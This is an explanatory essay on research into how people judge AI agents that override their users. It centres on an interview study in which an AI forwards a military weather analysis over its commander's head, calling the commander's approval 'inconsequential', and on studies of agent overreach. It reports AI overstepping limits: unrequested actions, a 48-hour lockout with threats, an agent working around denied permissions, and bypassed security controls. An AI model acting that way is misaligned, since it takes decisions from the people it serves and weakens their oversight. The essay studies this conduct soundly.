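# How members of the public judge an AI agent that overrides human instructions

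## The interview study and the scene people were asked to judge

An AI agent is software that can answer questions and also take actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or locking a screen. Today it is usually built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An agent mostly does what its user tells it to do, but sometimes it refuses, does more than the user wanted, or takes the matter to somebody else. People who see or hear about this form a moral opinion about it. Research on those opinions is new and draws on moral psychology and the study of how people communicate with machines.

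*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) examines what ordinary people count as bad conduct by an AI. Jaime Banks, who works at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, reasoned that people probably rely on the behaviour they can see when they decide whether to believe in the larger risks of AI, and when they weigh those risks against the benefits to themselves. She showed 28 people who were not AI experts a scene in which a user asks an AI to analyse the weather and advise whether to advance in a military operation. The AI completes the analysis, then goes around the user and sends the result to high-ranking superiors, with this justification: "My analysis is superior. The commander's approval is inconsequential." Of the 28 people, 20 called the AI's behaviour bad.

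Banks invented the scene, taking its premise from a 2019 paper about the chain of command (the order of ranks through which instructions, information and approval should pass) among software agents that fight battles in real-time strategy games. She then wrote the text with ChatGPT 3.5 so that the AI's lines would resemble what a language model really produces. Nobody observed an AI saying these words to an officer, and the haughty tone, which may have influenced people a good deal, came from this joint drafting.

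Banks summarises the scene twice, in slightly different ways. In one summary, the AI sends its analysis upward "instead of giving it to the interacting human only", so the user may have received it too and lost only control over who else sees it. In the other, the AI rejects the user's instructions and gives the information to a superior instead, which could mean the user receives nothing. The commander is presumably the user, though neither summary makes that explicit.

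### Overrides, wrongness and blame

An AI overrides a person when it goes against, beyond or around what they told it to do. It can refuse an instruction, or do the task and then something further that nobody wanted. It can also go around the person and deal with someone else, as in the weather scene, or make a decision that was the person's to make. A single episode can combine these. An AI that forwards a military analysis without asking has gone beyond the request and around the user, and has arguably decided for the user who should be informed.

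Banks calls the weather scene "subversion" rather than "override". The term comes from moral foundations theory, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues set out at length in 2013. The theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds and pairs each with a violation: care with harm, fairness with unfairness, loyalty with betrayal, purity with degradation, and authority with subversion. Some versions add liberty, paired with oppression. People differ in how much each concern matters to them, so an act that one person sees as a serious moral matter may seem to another like bad manners or a technical fault.

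The label identifies the concern that Banks built the scene around, but participants may see something else in it. Scenes with other labels can also include an override. Her scene for oppression includes one by any ordinary standard, although it involves no superior officer. A user asks an AI for some leisure entertainment. The AI looks at the user's work, decides that a deadline comes first and shuts off everything except work functions for 48 hours. When the user protests, it refuses to relent and threatens further restrictions.

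People who call an override bad can mean different things. Banks uses a scheme from a 2021 review by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which separates four kinds of moral judgement. The first is a quick evaluation of something as positive or negative. The second is a judgement about norms, that an act is forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The third is a judgement of wrongness, that the act was immoral. The fourth is a judgement of blame, about how far the agent is at fault. People can easily judge a machine's act to be wrong without blaming the machine. Somebody may think that sending the analysis over the commander's head was plainly wrong and still put all of the fault on the programmer.

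Machines can also be bad in a way unrelated to morals. Banks calls this functional badness, meaning that the machine is broken, unreliable, out of date, or makes mistakes. A satnav that leads a driver into a field is functionally bad, but few drivers would call it immoral. The boundary isn't sharp, because people can interpret a functional failure in moral terms. For example, a user might take a missing reply as a refusal rather than a malfunction.

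For each scene Banks asked: "Is this AI behavior good or bad, moral or immoral? Why?" The question combines the functional and moral senses of "good" and "bad", and it does not ask about blame. The headline figure of 20 people who answered that the behaviour was bad therefore does not show that 20 people found the AI immoral, still less that they blamed it.

### How the interviews worked

Banks recruited through posts on forums and social networks. Anyone aged 18 or over with enough English to express themselves could fill in a screening survey. She did not require experience with LLMs, because people can form moral views about AI from public discussion without having used it. From those willing to be interviewed, she chose 28 people who varied in occupation, education and political ideology. This method, called purposive sampling, aims to get a wide range of views from a small number of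 people, but unlike random sampling, it does not allow estimates of how common those views are in the population. The 28 included a nurse, a caregiver, a homemaker, an engineer, a web developer and several students. "Non-expert" therefore means something like "not an AI specialist", and a few participants were clearly familiar with software.

The interviewees lean liberal because conservatives were less likely to answer the screening survey and to accept an interview invitation. Banks had wanted political variety because ideology is a known proxy for differences in moral values. The imbalance could matter more for a scene about authority than for other scenes. Haidt and Graham argued in 2007 that conservatives have moral intuitions, including respect for authority, that liberals may fail to recognise as moral. If that carries over to machines, a balanced sample might have condemned the AI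 more often, or more people might have given insubordination as their reason. The opposite is also possible, since the AI in the scene reports to higher authority. We can't tell from the 28 interviews which of these guesses is right.

Each interview lasted about an hour, over Zoom. Banks asked participants what they thought an LLM was, how it worked and how they used one, and then how these AIs can be good and how they can be bad, before showing them the scenes. This order, from general to concrete, follows construal level theory in psychology, which holds that people judge a remote event by abstract principle and pay more attention to circumstances when an event feels close. Banks wanted to capture both ways of thinking in the same person. What participants said before they saw any scene is a separate body of evidence.

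The scenes were seven screenshots of a ChatGPT window, which Banks shared on screen. Five depict violations of the established moral foundations. She added the other two, on oppression and dishonesty, because both themes are prominent in public talk about AI. She told participants that the exchanges were not real but were possible, and that the AI's language was like that of real systems. She asked them to treat the scenes as real as far as they could. Participants first described each scene in their own words, then gave a verdict and their reasons. Asking for a description first is a sensible precaution because it shows when a participant has understood a scene differently from the person who wrote it.

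This design carries some risk of priming. Before showing people the screenshots, the interviewer asked them how AI can be bad, and she had written all seven exchanges as violations. Participants might reasonably have inferred that each scene had something wrong with it. Their answers suggest that any priming had limits, because in one scene only six of 28 people called the AI's behaviour bad.

Banks analysed the answers by inductive thematic analysis, drawing the categories from the material instead of a list made beforehand. She followed the procedure that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described in 2006 and worked in five stages. She read the transcripts closely, attached a short code to each relevant remark, grouped the codes into themes, reviewed the themes, and named and defined them with reference to existing research. In the scenes she coded any negative remark about the AI's behaviour,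 whether or not it fitted the moral foundation she had in mind when writing the scene. For example, she coded a complaint about rudeness in the subversion scene as a complaint about rudeness. This makes the results more informative than a check on whether people recognised subversion.

One person did all of the coding. This is often the case in thematic analysis and doesn't make it worse at finding themes, but the numbers attached to the themes need more caution, because another coder might have divided the remarks differently or assigned some of them to a neighbouring theme. Banks lists the single coder among the study's limitations, along with the small convenience sample and the narrow set of events, and she calls the framework she builds on the results tentative.

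Banks posted the study as a preprint on 6 November 2025. In January 2026 the record showed a single version and no journal reference, so there was no sign at that point that outside reviewers had checked it. The US Army Research Office paid for the research, and the paper includes the usual statement that the conclusions are the author's own. Nothing in the write-up suggests that the sponsor shaped the findings, but the scene most relevant to overrides has a military setting, so a reader may want to know who had an interest in the question.

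### What the 28 people answered

The table shows the verdicts on the subversion scene alongside those on the other six scenes. A dash means Banks gives no figure for that answer, and the last column covers the rest of the 28 interviewees.

| Scene | What the AI does | Bad | Mixed | Good | Other or not described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Urges a user who wants help with the structure of a paper to embrace chaos and contradiction | 25 | – | – | 3 |
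| Oppression | Shuts off a worker's non-work functions for 48 hours and refuses to relent | 21 | 7 | – | 0 |
| **Subversion** | **Sends a military weather analysis over its user's head** | **20** | **5** | **–** | **3** |
| Unfairness | Wins a coin-toss game three times running, possibly by cheating | 20 | 6 | – | 2 |
| Harm | Demoralises a user who asked for a confidence boost | 16 | 3 | – | 9 |
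| Dishonesty | Invents attractions for a holiday in Hawaii, flying dogs included | 15 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Betrayal | Reveals that it uses the chat history for its own improvement and for profit | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

Twenty of the 28 participants (71%) condemned what the AI did. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 53% to 85%. They were not, so the figure is best taken as a sign that condemnation was the usual response in this group. The five who gave mixed verdicts generally thought that the AI was acting for safety. Banks does not describe the answers of the remaining three, so there is no reason to count them as approval.

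The ranking of the scenes also deserves some scepticism, because some of the gaps are small. The AI that talked nonsense about an essay was condemned by 25 participants, and the weather AI that went around a commander before a military advance by 20. That order is surprising if people judge mainly by what is at stake, but the difference is only five people. Subversion and oppression differ by one person, which is too little to base any argument on. The betrayal scene does stand out, because most participants were of two minds about it. They did not generally condemn whatever an AI did in these screenshots, so the 20 verdicts against the weather AI carry somewhat more weight.

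Banks sorted the complaints about the subversion scene into five themes. The most common, raised by 14 participants, was unauthorised action (acting without consent or beyond what the user had requested). Resistance (ignoring the user or bypassing the chain of command) had 17 mentions from 11 participants, and non-performance (failing to deliver what the user wanted) had 17 mentions from nine. Aggression (such as seizing control or behaving antisocially) had 15 mentions from 11 participants, and trespass (taking on a standing that people reserve for humans) had 10 mentions from nine.

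The larger numbers count mentions, not people. A mention is a distinct remark that Banks assigned to a theme, and one participant can make several. The 59 mentions of resistance, non-performance, aggression and trespass come from 19 people, about three each. "17 mentions of resistance" therefore doesn't mean that 17 of the 28 participants raised it. The themes also can't be added together as if each represented a separate group, because the same person can object that nobody gave permission, that the AI was rude and that it left the job undone. Two participants appear under all five themes.

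The participant lists under the five themes include 20 different people, the same number who called the behaviour bad. Banks illustrates unauthorised action with quotations from two others, who appear in none of the lists. A plausible explanation is that the lists cover only people who condemned the AI outright, and people with mixed or undescribed verdicts had some of the same complaints. If so, the counts understate how widely the complaints were shared.

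The themes are also less distinct than their separate counts make them look. Banks files "going beyond the prompt" under unauthorised action and "unnecessary action" under non-performance, although an AI that forwards a document nobody asked it to forward has done both. "Not deferring to client" falls under resistance, while an inappropriate claim of superiority falls under trespass. A second coder could have classified a handful of remarks differently and changed the order of the themes. Lack of permission would probably still be a common complaint, since 14 participants raised it, but resistance, with 17 mentions, might well not stay ahead of aggression, with 15, since 11 people mentioned each.

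### Six features in one scene

A reader who learns that 20 of 28 people condemned the AI will want to know what they condemned. The scene makes this hard to answer, because the AI does several objectionable or excusable things at once:

- It acts without permission. Nobody asked it to send the analysis to anyone else.
- It bypasses the user, the very person who set the task.
- It escalates upward. The recipients outrank the user, so the AI disregards one authority while it informs a higher one. Sending the same file to a colleague, a newspaper or the enemy would be a different act.
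- It is arrogant. It claims superior judgement and calls a human's approval inconsequential.
- It may have a safety purpose. Weather can cost lives in a military advance, and some participants assumed that the AI wanted to protect people, although the justification Banks quotes refers to its own superiority and not to any danger.
- It completes the analysis. The work that the user requested exists and, according to Banks's summary, the AI did it successfully.

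Some of these features should push a verdict towards "bad" and others away from it. Whether people minded only the AI's arrogant tone or only its lack of permission, 20 of 28 would condemn the scene as Banks wrote it. No participant saw a version in which the AI wrote a polite note to say that it had copied in headquarters because of a storm warning. That version would distinguish the two explanations, because people would condemn it if they minded only the lack of permission but not if they minded only the arrogance.

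If each of the six features is either present or absent, the scene has 2⁶ = 64 possible versions. The effect of a single feature is the difference between the share of people who condemn a version that has it and the share who condemn an otherwise identical version without it. Banks's participants judged only one of the 64 versions, so for each feature the study gives one of these shares, and careful analysis cannot supply the other. Interviewing 2,800 people about the same screenshot would narrow the interval around 71% but would not reveal the effect of any feature.

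Features can also interact. Arrogance might be harmless in an AI that had permission to forward its reports but infuriating in one that did not. Tone would then have no single effect, and a researcher would need at least four versions of the scene (with or without permission, polite or arrogant) to find out how much it matters. The summary of the scene also omits whether the advice was correct and what happened afterwards, so people can imagine different endings and in effect judge different acts. One participant filled the gap unprompted by remarking that "chaos happens".

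Comparing the seven scenes with one another does not solve the problem. The AI in the oppression scene also overrides its user but does not escalate to anyone, and it drew 21 condemnations to the weather AI's 20. These similar counts don't show that escalation has no effect, because the oppression scene also has a different setting and harm, an outright refusal and a threat. Those differences could easily hide an effect of escalation in either direction.

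Banks asked people for their reasons, which are useful but weaker evidence of what caused their judgments than they seem. A person who dislikes the AI's tone may say "it had no authorisation" because that is a more respectable objection. Banks notes that she had access only to what people could put into words, and that people do not always have the words for what they intuitively feel. Counting how often a participant mentions a consideration also does not measure how much it influenced them. A participant might mention the missing permission three times in passing but have made up their mind because of the single sentence about the commander.

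Researchers can separate the features with an experiment that changes only one of them. In many such studies, each person reads a randomly assigned version of a vignette, a short written scene, and the versions differ only in that feature. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their verdicts differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the text.

Researchers can apply the same logic to a live conversation, though this takes more work. *DiSCoKit* (Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software toolkit that puts a working chatbot inside an online survey. The survey platform assigns each participant to a condition, and a program linking the survey to the chatbot supplies the hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, for that condition. The program records every turn of the chat, so researchers can check later whether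 the AI did what they intended. They can also change the instructions partway through, so that a helpful assistant becomes obstructive on the next page of the survey. For the weather scene, one group might chat with an AI that forwards the analysis with a boast, and another group with an AI that forwards the same analysis with an apology.

Banks and colleagues say that whatever participants type, the AI's behaviour must stay highly consistent across conditions except for the variable under study. They acknowledge that this is hard with a language model. A system prompt guides the model but doesn't guarantee its behaviour, which can vary from one session to the next, and the model's training may conflict with the instructions. For example, a model trained to be courteous may not reliably insult a commander on request. Vignettes avoid this variation because the text is fixed, but their readers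 only imagine the AI.

Open interviews also help experimenters learn which features to vary. Someone designing a study of AI insubordination without interviews would probably think of permission and rank. They would be less likely to test whether people see an AI that has finished its analysis as having failed to do its job, yet nine of Banks's participants made complaints of that kind about this scene.

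## First view: the AI did wrong because nobody authorised it

People who hold this view object that the AI acted without permission, whatever they think of its forecast. A user who asks for a weather analysis and advice still gets to decide who else sees the result. An AI that sends it to the generals makes that decision for the user, even if the forecast turns out to be perfect and the generals are grateful. Similarly, an accountant who moves a client's savings into a better fund without asking may make the client richer, but the client can still fairly complain.

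The most common complaint about the subversion scene in the interviews by Banks was that the AI acted without authorisation, which for some participants included its failure to reach a consensus with the user. P25 said that the AI "goes a little alpha and moves into an action state", perhaps "out of the charter of what that relationship should be". P24 objected that it had made itself into something "beyond what I've engaged [it] to be". Both use the language of hiring. A plumber hired to fix a tap would similarly break the arrangement by rewiring the kitchen, even if the wiring was old.

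If people object to the lack of permission, learning that somebody had given it should change their verdict. Banks did not test this, but some participants came close to suggesting it. Many, especially those with mixed verdicts, said their answer depended on the user's preferences and earlier interactions with the AI. In the oppression scene, which involves a 48-hour lockout, most of the seven people with mixed verdicts said they couldn't tell whether the worker had asked for the lockout or a manager had approved it. Some who condemned the AI added that their answer would depend on whether the user had asked for this. People install apps that block social media until the evening and would be annoyed if the app gave in at the first protest, so whether a lockout is acceptable depends largely on permission.

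### Exceeding, defying and bypassing

Banks's theme of resistance, which includes insubordination and acting against what the human wants, is similar to the complaint that nobody authorised the AI. Participants treated the two as the same, as most people would in conversation. But acting without authorisation, disobeying an instruction and acting against what the human wants are three separate wrongs, and an AI can commit any one of them without the others.

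An AI exceeds a request when it does more than the user asked, even if the user has no view on the extra work. For example, an AI that is asked to analyse the weather and adds a paragraph on road conditions has exceeded the request, though few commanders would mind.

An AI defies its user only if it goes against a wish that the user has stated, as the worker does when protesting against the lockout, or has made obvious. An AI can defy its user without exceeding its authority, by declining to do what the user asked.

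An AI can bypass a chain of command only in an organisation with ranks, and it may do so with the user's consent. Suppose a lieutenant tells the AI to send the forecast straight to the general. The AI has done what its user wanted, but the captain in between still has grounds for complaint. The lieutenant's consent doesn't settle whether the AI did wrong, because the rule also protects other people. A later section discusses whether an organisation's approval would settle it.

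The weather AI does more than it was asked and bypasses its user, but Banks's two summaries differ on whether it also defies the user. A participant who said "it had no right to do that" could have been objecting to any of these three things, and each has a different remedy. An AI that tends to exceed requests should ask first, and one that defies its user should stop when told to. An AI that bypasses the chain of command may need to do more than ask its user.

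### Consent was missing in the betrayal scene too

Responses to the betrayal scene do not fit this view well. In the scene, an AI uses the chat history to give a deeper answer that satisfies the user, then reveals that it also uses that history for its own improvement and profit. Nothing in Banks's summary suggests that the user agreed to this. If missing consent were enough for people to condemn an AI, most should have condemned this one, but only six did, and six called its behaviour good.

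Participants who condemned the AI mostly cited an assumed lack of consent, or uncertainty about how it was using the data. Of the 15 participants with mixed verdicts, ten weighed good points, such as better performance or the AI's openness, against missing consent or poor privacy. They treated the lack of consent as a real fault that other things could outweigh. The other five thought the user should have known better, which fits the fourth view. Those who approved said that the AI had followed instructions and done its job.

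A defender of the view could reply that users did consent, since everybody has heard that chatbot companies learn from conversations, and a person who keeps typing has arguably accepted it. As one participant, P10, put it, "I think the AI is being AI." But if people can consent by continuing to use a service whose practices they know, then authorisation no longer depends on anybody saying yes, and implied consent might also cover an AI that overrides its user.

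Several differences between the weather scene and the betrayal scene could explain when people condemn an AI for acting without consent. The chatbot user had asked for an answer based on the history, so the disputed use at least extended that request. The practice was also familiar, whereas people don't expect a weather assistant to write to the generals. Finally, the commander lost a decision they were about to make, while the chatbot user did not. Once superiors have the analysis, nobody can give the commander back the choice of whether to send it. This last difference seems the most promising explanation, but the scenes differ in too many ways to establish it. Research on people who supervise working or simulated agents can provide more evidence.

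### What users want from an agent and what they let it do

Four studies from 2026 bear on this view, but none sampled the general public. Their participants were paid online testers, software practitioners, experienced users of AI agents, and computer science students. The researchers asked about approval, trust and seriousness, but not whether anything was immoral. Their results can show which unauthorised acts people mind, but not how many members of the public would call those acts wrong.

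The study with the most ordinary participants is Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. In it, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the goals the participant had been given. The other seven went beyond those goals, and Yan calls them overreach.

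Participants controlled the assistant in one of three ways. Thirty-four allowed or denied every action. For another 44, a language model allowed routine actions and referred doubtful ones, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 began by writing standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each kind, they could allow the action, have the assistant ask first, or forbid the action.

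The table shows how often people said yes when the assistant asked to do something beyond its task. It combines the two groups without standing rules because all 78 people in them decided on all seven actions. People who wrote rules were asked about an action only if their rule told the assistant to ask.

| Action beyond the task | Yes, among 78 people without rules | Yes, among rule-writers who were asked |
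|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 67 (86%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 34 (44%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 31 (40%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 30 (38%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 28 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 28 (36%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20 (26%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

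No participant's task called for any of these actions, yet the share of people without rules who allowed them ranged from 26% to 86%. People therefore don't reject an action simply because it exceeds their request. They were happy for the assistant to ring the airport but much less happy for it to announce their holiday. Approval was higher among people who had written rules, but this is harder to interpret. Those who had forbidden a kind of action never saw it, so the people left may have been more permissive to begin with, and Yan says the study can't identify why they approved more.

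This is less damaging to the authorisation view than it looks, because the assistant asked, and a person who says yes to a phone call has authorised it. The rules people wrote also fit this view. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 forbade it to act, and only 10 let it go ahead. Even for private information, where every action in the script was overreach and a ban would have blocked nothing useful, 23 of the 35 people chose to be asked and 10 chose a ban. They couldn't have known how the script would turn out, since they wrote the rules before the day began, but most still mainly wanted to make the decision themselves.

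Asking for permission did not keep the assistant to its task. The rule-writers' setup blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action individually did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under their rules, 133 ran because the participant said yes when asked. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers after the random allocation had ended, but the gap was similar (25 points) among those recruited earlier. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake. At the end, participants marked each action that had run as fine, unwanted or unsure. Yan does not report those answers, which would have come closest to a judgement of the act itself.

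Yan separates whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted the assistant to take it unprompted, a distinction that the word "authorised" tends to blur. The airport ride was part of the task, but somebody might still want the assistant to check before spending $35.

Software practitioners describe a similar gap. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files. Both agents stayed within their technical limits but did things the users had not requested. In the survey, 67% said they were less likely to grant a permission request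 that did not fit the task, so practitioners judge a permission partly by its purpose.

An agent can disappoint its user even when the task plainly includes the action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, so the agent did not exceed its instructions by sending it. Yet students gave this task the lowest trust rating of the five (3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5) and the highest rating for wanting the agent to ask before acting (4.65). Across the tasks, they expressed regret when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as a success. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this delegation regret. The students evidently wanted to see the email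 before it was sent, even though they had asked the agent to send it.

This is good evidence for the core of the authorisation view, that an act can be unwelcome even when it succeeds. But the ratings come from 20 students at one university who were new to agents, and they cover a single email task.

### What reversibility adds

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust falls when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. Their students also had the agent check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. A mistake could lower a grade, but the students could verify the answer themselves, and they did not react as they had to the email to a professor, which couldn't be unsent. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including who reads the result, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

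Practitioners reason similarly. Of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 98% were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23% would never allow deletion. How much harm a command does can depend on whether the machine has a backup. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, to make an agent's mistakes recoverable.

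Reversibility can't fully explain these judgments, though. A phone call to the airport is irreversible and reaches an outsider, yet 86% of the people without rules in Yan's experiment allowed it. Reading bank transactions changes nothing that would need restoring, but they refused it about as often as permanently deleting a timesheet. The practitioners generally liked read-only access, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. People seem to judge an action by how it will affect them afterwards. A confirmed flight gives them nothing to regret, but other people can see a public post, and restoring a backup can't undo the loss of privacy when an agent reads private messages.

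This helps explain the betrayal scene. The chatbot used information the user had already handed over, and the disclosure left the user no worse off than they had probably assumed. In the weather scene, by contrast, the commander's superiors have read an analysis that the commander might have wanted to question or withhold. Missing consent appears to matter most when the act removes a decision the person expected to make and has an effect they can't undo. I expect a good experiment would confirm this, but none of these studies varied both factors while holding everything else fixed.

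### When the user has already said no

Users seem to mind more when an agent defies a refusal than when it exceeds a request. One of the practitioners was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a fault, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said, and called this "pretty bizarre". Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may have done nothing forbidden. When one method is blocked, agents look for another, and often the user wants that. A refusal can mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and the agent can't tell which when the user only clicks "deny".

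Ratings from experienced users point the same way. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to help find those in which an agent had handled delegated work in a way the user did not expect. They identified 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types. Several correspond to the wrongs in this section:

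- Breaking an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of the reports.
- Expanding the task beyond what the user had sanctioned made up 7.5%.
- Taking a consequential step without asking made up 4.2%.
- Bypassing or disabling a security control made up 1.3%.

These shares reflect what people choose to post about. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people with long experience of agents, nearly half of them software engineers, and found that the shares did not correspond to how often these users had encountered each failure. Each participant read short scenes depicting five of the failures and rated how serious they were, so each type received only 14 to 17 ratings.

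Raters judged bypassing a security control the most serious failure, with an estimated mean of 4.24 out of 5, and it also made them markedly less willing to delegate again. Of the failures listed, it is the closest to overriding a refusal, because a security control is a standing prohibition. But bypassing one is also dangerous in itself, which could account for much of the rating. Mittal and colleagues report no comparable difference for expanding a task or breaking an instruction, though with so few raters they could easily have missed a moderate one. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who only found it plausible.

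The studies provide a good deal of evidence about agents that exceed a request and some about agents that defy instructions. They provide almost none about agents that bypass a chain of command, because none of the agents studied went over its user's head to a superior.

### No instruction lists everything it permits

The obvious objection to the authorisation view is that no user can name every step an agent will need to take. Someone who types "fix this code" doesn't say which files to open, and someone who types "get me to the airport" doesn't mention a payment. Mittal and colleagues call this unavoidable, because people delegate in loose, everyday language and leave the agent a good deal of discretion over how to do the work. If an AI did wrong whenever it took a step that nobody had named, every useful agent would do wrong constantly.

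A sensible defender of the view will concede that a request authorises any step its author would expect as part of the job, even if they didn't think to mention it. It covers paying for the airport ride but not posting about the trip. People treat human assistants this way, and the approach works well in easy cases.

The difficult cases are the ones in between, where the agent has to guess. An AI might reason that it doesn't need to ask because its user would have agreed. Yan's results show how unreliable that guess can be. Before the simulated day, participants had said which actions they would want the assistant never to take. When the assistant later asked the rule-writers about those kinds of actions, they approved 24 of 56. An agent that assumed they would refuse would have been wrong in 43% of these cases, and one that assumed they would approve would have been wrong in the other 57%.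 Neither assumption would have been reliable, so the agent has a strong reason to ask.

An agent in doubt risks upsetting users much less by asking once than by going ahead. The users Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated asking unnecessarily at 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, among the mildest of the 23 failures. They placed failing to ask before a consequential step among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice.

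Asking for approval becomes less useful when an agent does it often. One practitioner called reading and approving every request "exhausting", and a third of those surveyed admitted that they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts among users of the coding agent Claude Code. If an agent asks about everything, its user ends up authorising steps without reading or deciding on them, and the authorisation becomes a formality. The view works best as a demand that an agent ask before a step that is unexpected and hard to undo, and otherwise proceed without asking.

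The weather AI fails even this relaxed test. It had to decide whether to send one message that it could not take back, and asking the commander one question would have settled the matter. The AI also called the commander's approval inconsequential, which makes its action hard to excuse as an honest misreading of a vague request. That excuse would be more plausible if the AI had assumed the commander approved.

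## Second view: the AI failed at its job and took a place that is not a machine's

Even if the commander had given the AI permission in advance to send its forecasts to anyone, many people would still dislike an assistant that hands a commander's analysis to the generals and calls the commander's opinion irrelevant. They might say that it did a poor job, because a good assistant serves the person it works for, or that it behaved like an officer, which software has no business doing. People who hold the strongest form of this view believe that an AI exists to help people with their own aims. To them, an AI that overrides its user has failed at that, however good its forecast, and has claimed a status that no machine can have.

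Non-performance, aggression and trespass, three of the themes Banks found in the subversion scene, belong to this view. Of the 20 people whose complaints she lists, 19 raised at least one of these themes. But 18 of the 20 also complained that the AI acted without authorisation or resisted its user, so hardly anyone's listed complaints fall under this view alone.

### A finished analysis that still counted as a failure

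The complaints that the AI failed at its job make more sense if the job included more than producing a correct forecast. Banks groups under this theme remarks that the AI did not deliver what the user requested, that it did something unnecessary, and that it probably overlooked the context.

People who ask for work usually have a recipient in mind. A locksmith who cuts a perfect key but posts it to the customer's landlord has not done what the customer wanted. The commander likewise asked for an analysis to use, and may have wanted to check it before anyone else saw it. One of Banks's summaries leaves open the possibility that the commander received nothing. Any participants who understood the scene that way would have seen the AI as failing to deliver the analysis.

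The remarks about context are about the quality of the advice. A weather model may accurately predict when a storm will arrive, but a decision to advance also depends on how tired the troops are and what the enemy is doing. An AI that has only weather data and sends its superiors a conclusion as though it settled the matter has given bad advice, even if the forecast is right. Banks describes part of this theme as an illegitimate claim to authority by something that lacks contextual, emotional or moral understanding.

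Seven of the nine people who complained that the AI didn't do its job also complained that it acted without authorisation, so the first complaint may sometimes have been another way of making the second. A researcher could test this by having the AI give the commander the full analysis before copying in the generals. Only people who minded the missing permission should still object to this version.

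### Taking control and claiming a rank

On aggression, Banks quotes P01, who called the AI's conduct "pretty much rebellion". That word usually describes people who defy authority, and rarely a machine that malfunctions. Banks noticed that participants talked about this scene, more than the others, as if the AI had acted independently and with intentions. Some found the scene unrealistic because they had never come across an AI that acted on its own, and the chatbots they knew tended to flatter them.

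Trespass covers claiming superiority, being inappropriately humanlike, and acting without moral or emotional accountability. P19 saw no reason to think that the AI "actually understands the consequences of its actions". A captain who goes over a colonel's head risks their career if they are wrong, which gives the generals some reason to take the captain seriously, but the AI risks nothing. On this reasoning, the same message is worse coming from an AI than from a junior officer.

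Unlike aggression, which concerns how the AI treats its user and which an apology might put right, trespass concerns what kind of thing the AI is. Good manners may not help with it and can even make it worse. In the harm scene, where a user asks for a confidence boost and the AI belittles them, nine participants objected to what Banks calls affectation. They found the AI's expressions of feeling insincere, or thought it should not be dealing with somebody's personal life at all. P20 compared these expressions to greeting cards and doubted an AI could know what a bad day feels like. An AI that went over the commander's head with a heartfelt message about the safety of the troops could draw the same complaint.

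### An AI that argued for chaos

In the degradation scene, a user wants help structuring a paper, and the AI recommends disorder and contradiction, declaring that "logical consistency is a prison." The scene involves no chain of command, but 25 of the 28 participants still called the AI's behaviour bad.

Nineteen participants complained that the AI was unhelpful or did something other than what the user had requested. Sixteen complained that it argued, insisted or ignored the user. P07 accepted that an AI might suggest an approach but thought it was bad to force one on the user. Eleven thought something was wrong with the AI, perhaps because somebody had hacked it or trained it poorly, and nine said its advice made no sense.

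This fits the second view well, because the AI failed at its task and was unpleasant about it. The scene doesn't separate failure from disobedience, though. An AI that pushes chaos on someone who asked for structure is also overriding that person's request.

Participants also saw the AI differently in the two scenes. P25 described the essay AI as "AI gone wild", and many participants said they would stop using it and find another model, as they might with a faulty product. Banks reports no theme of dysfunction for the weather scene. The weather AI had carried out a difficult task competently before it bypassed its user, which may be why people described it as rebelling instead of breaking down. If so, a more capable AI would attract more moral criticism than a less capable one for the same override.

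### Between malfunction and immorality

In nearly all of the scenes, participants complained that the AI did not do its job or that it behaved badly towards the user. Banks calls the bad behaviour discordance, which means creating friction by breaking social norms, for example by being rude, aggressive, insincere or severe. For each scene, the table shows how many participants were listed under non-performance and how many under the theme closest to discordance.

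| Scene | Non-performance | Closest theme to discordance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | Affectation: 9 |
| Unfairness | 4 | Impropriety: 9 |
| **Subversion** | **9** | **Aggression: 11** |
| Degradation | 19 | Belligerence: 16 |
| Oppression | 10 | Antisociality: 10 |
| Dishonesty | 6 | Obstinacy or false friendliness: 4 |

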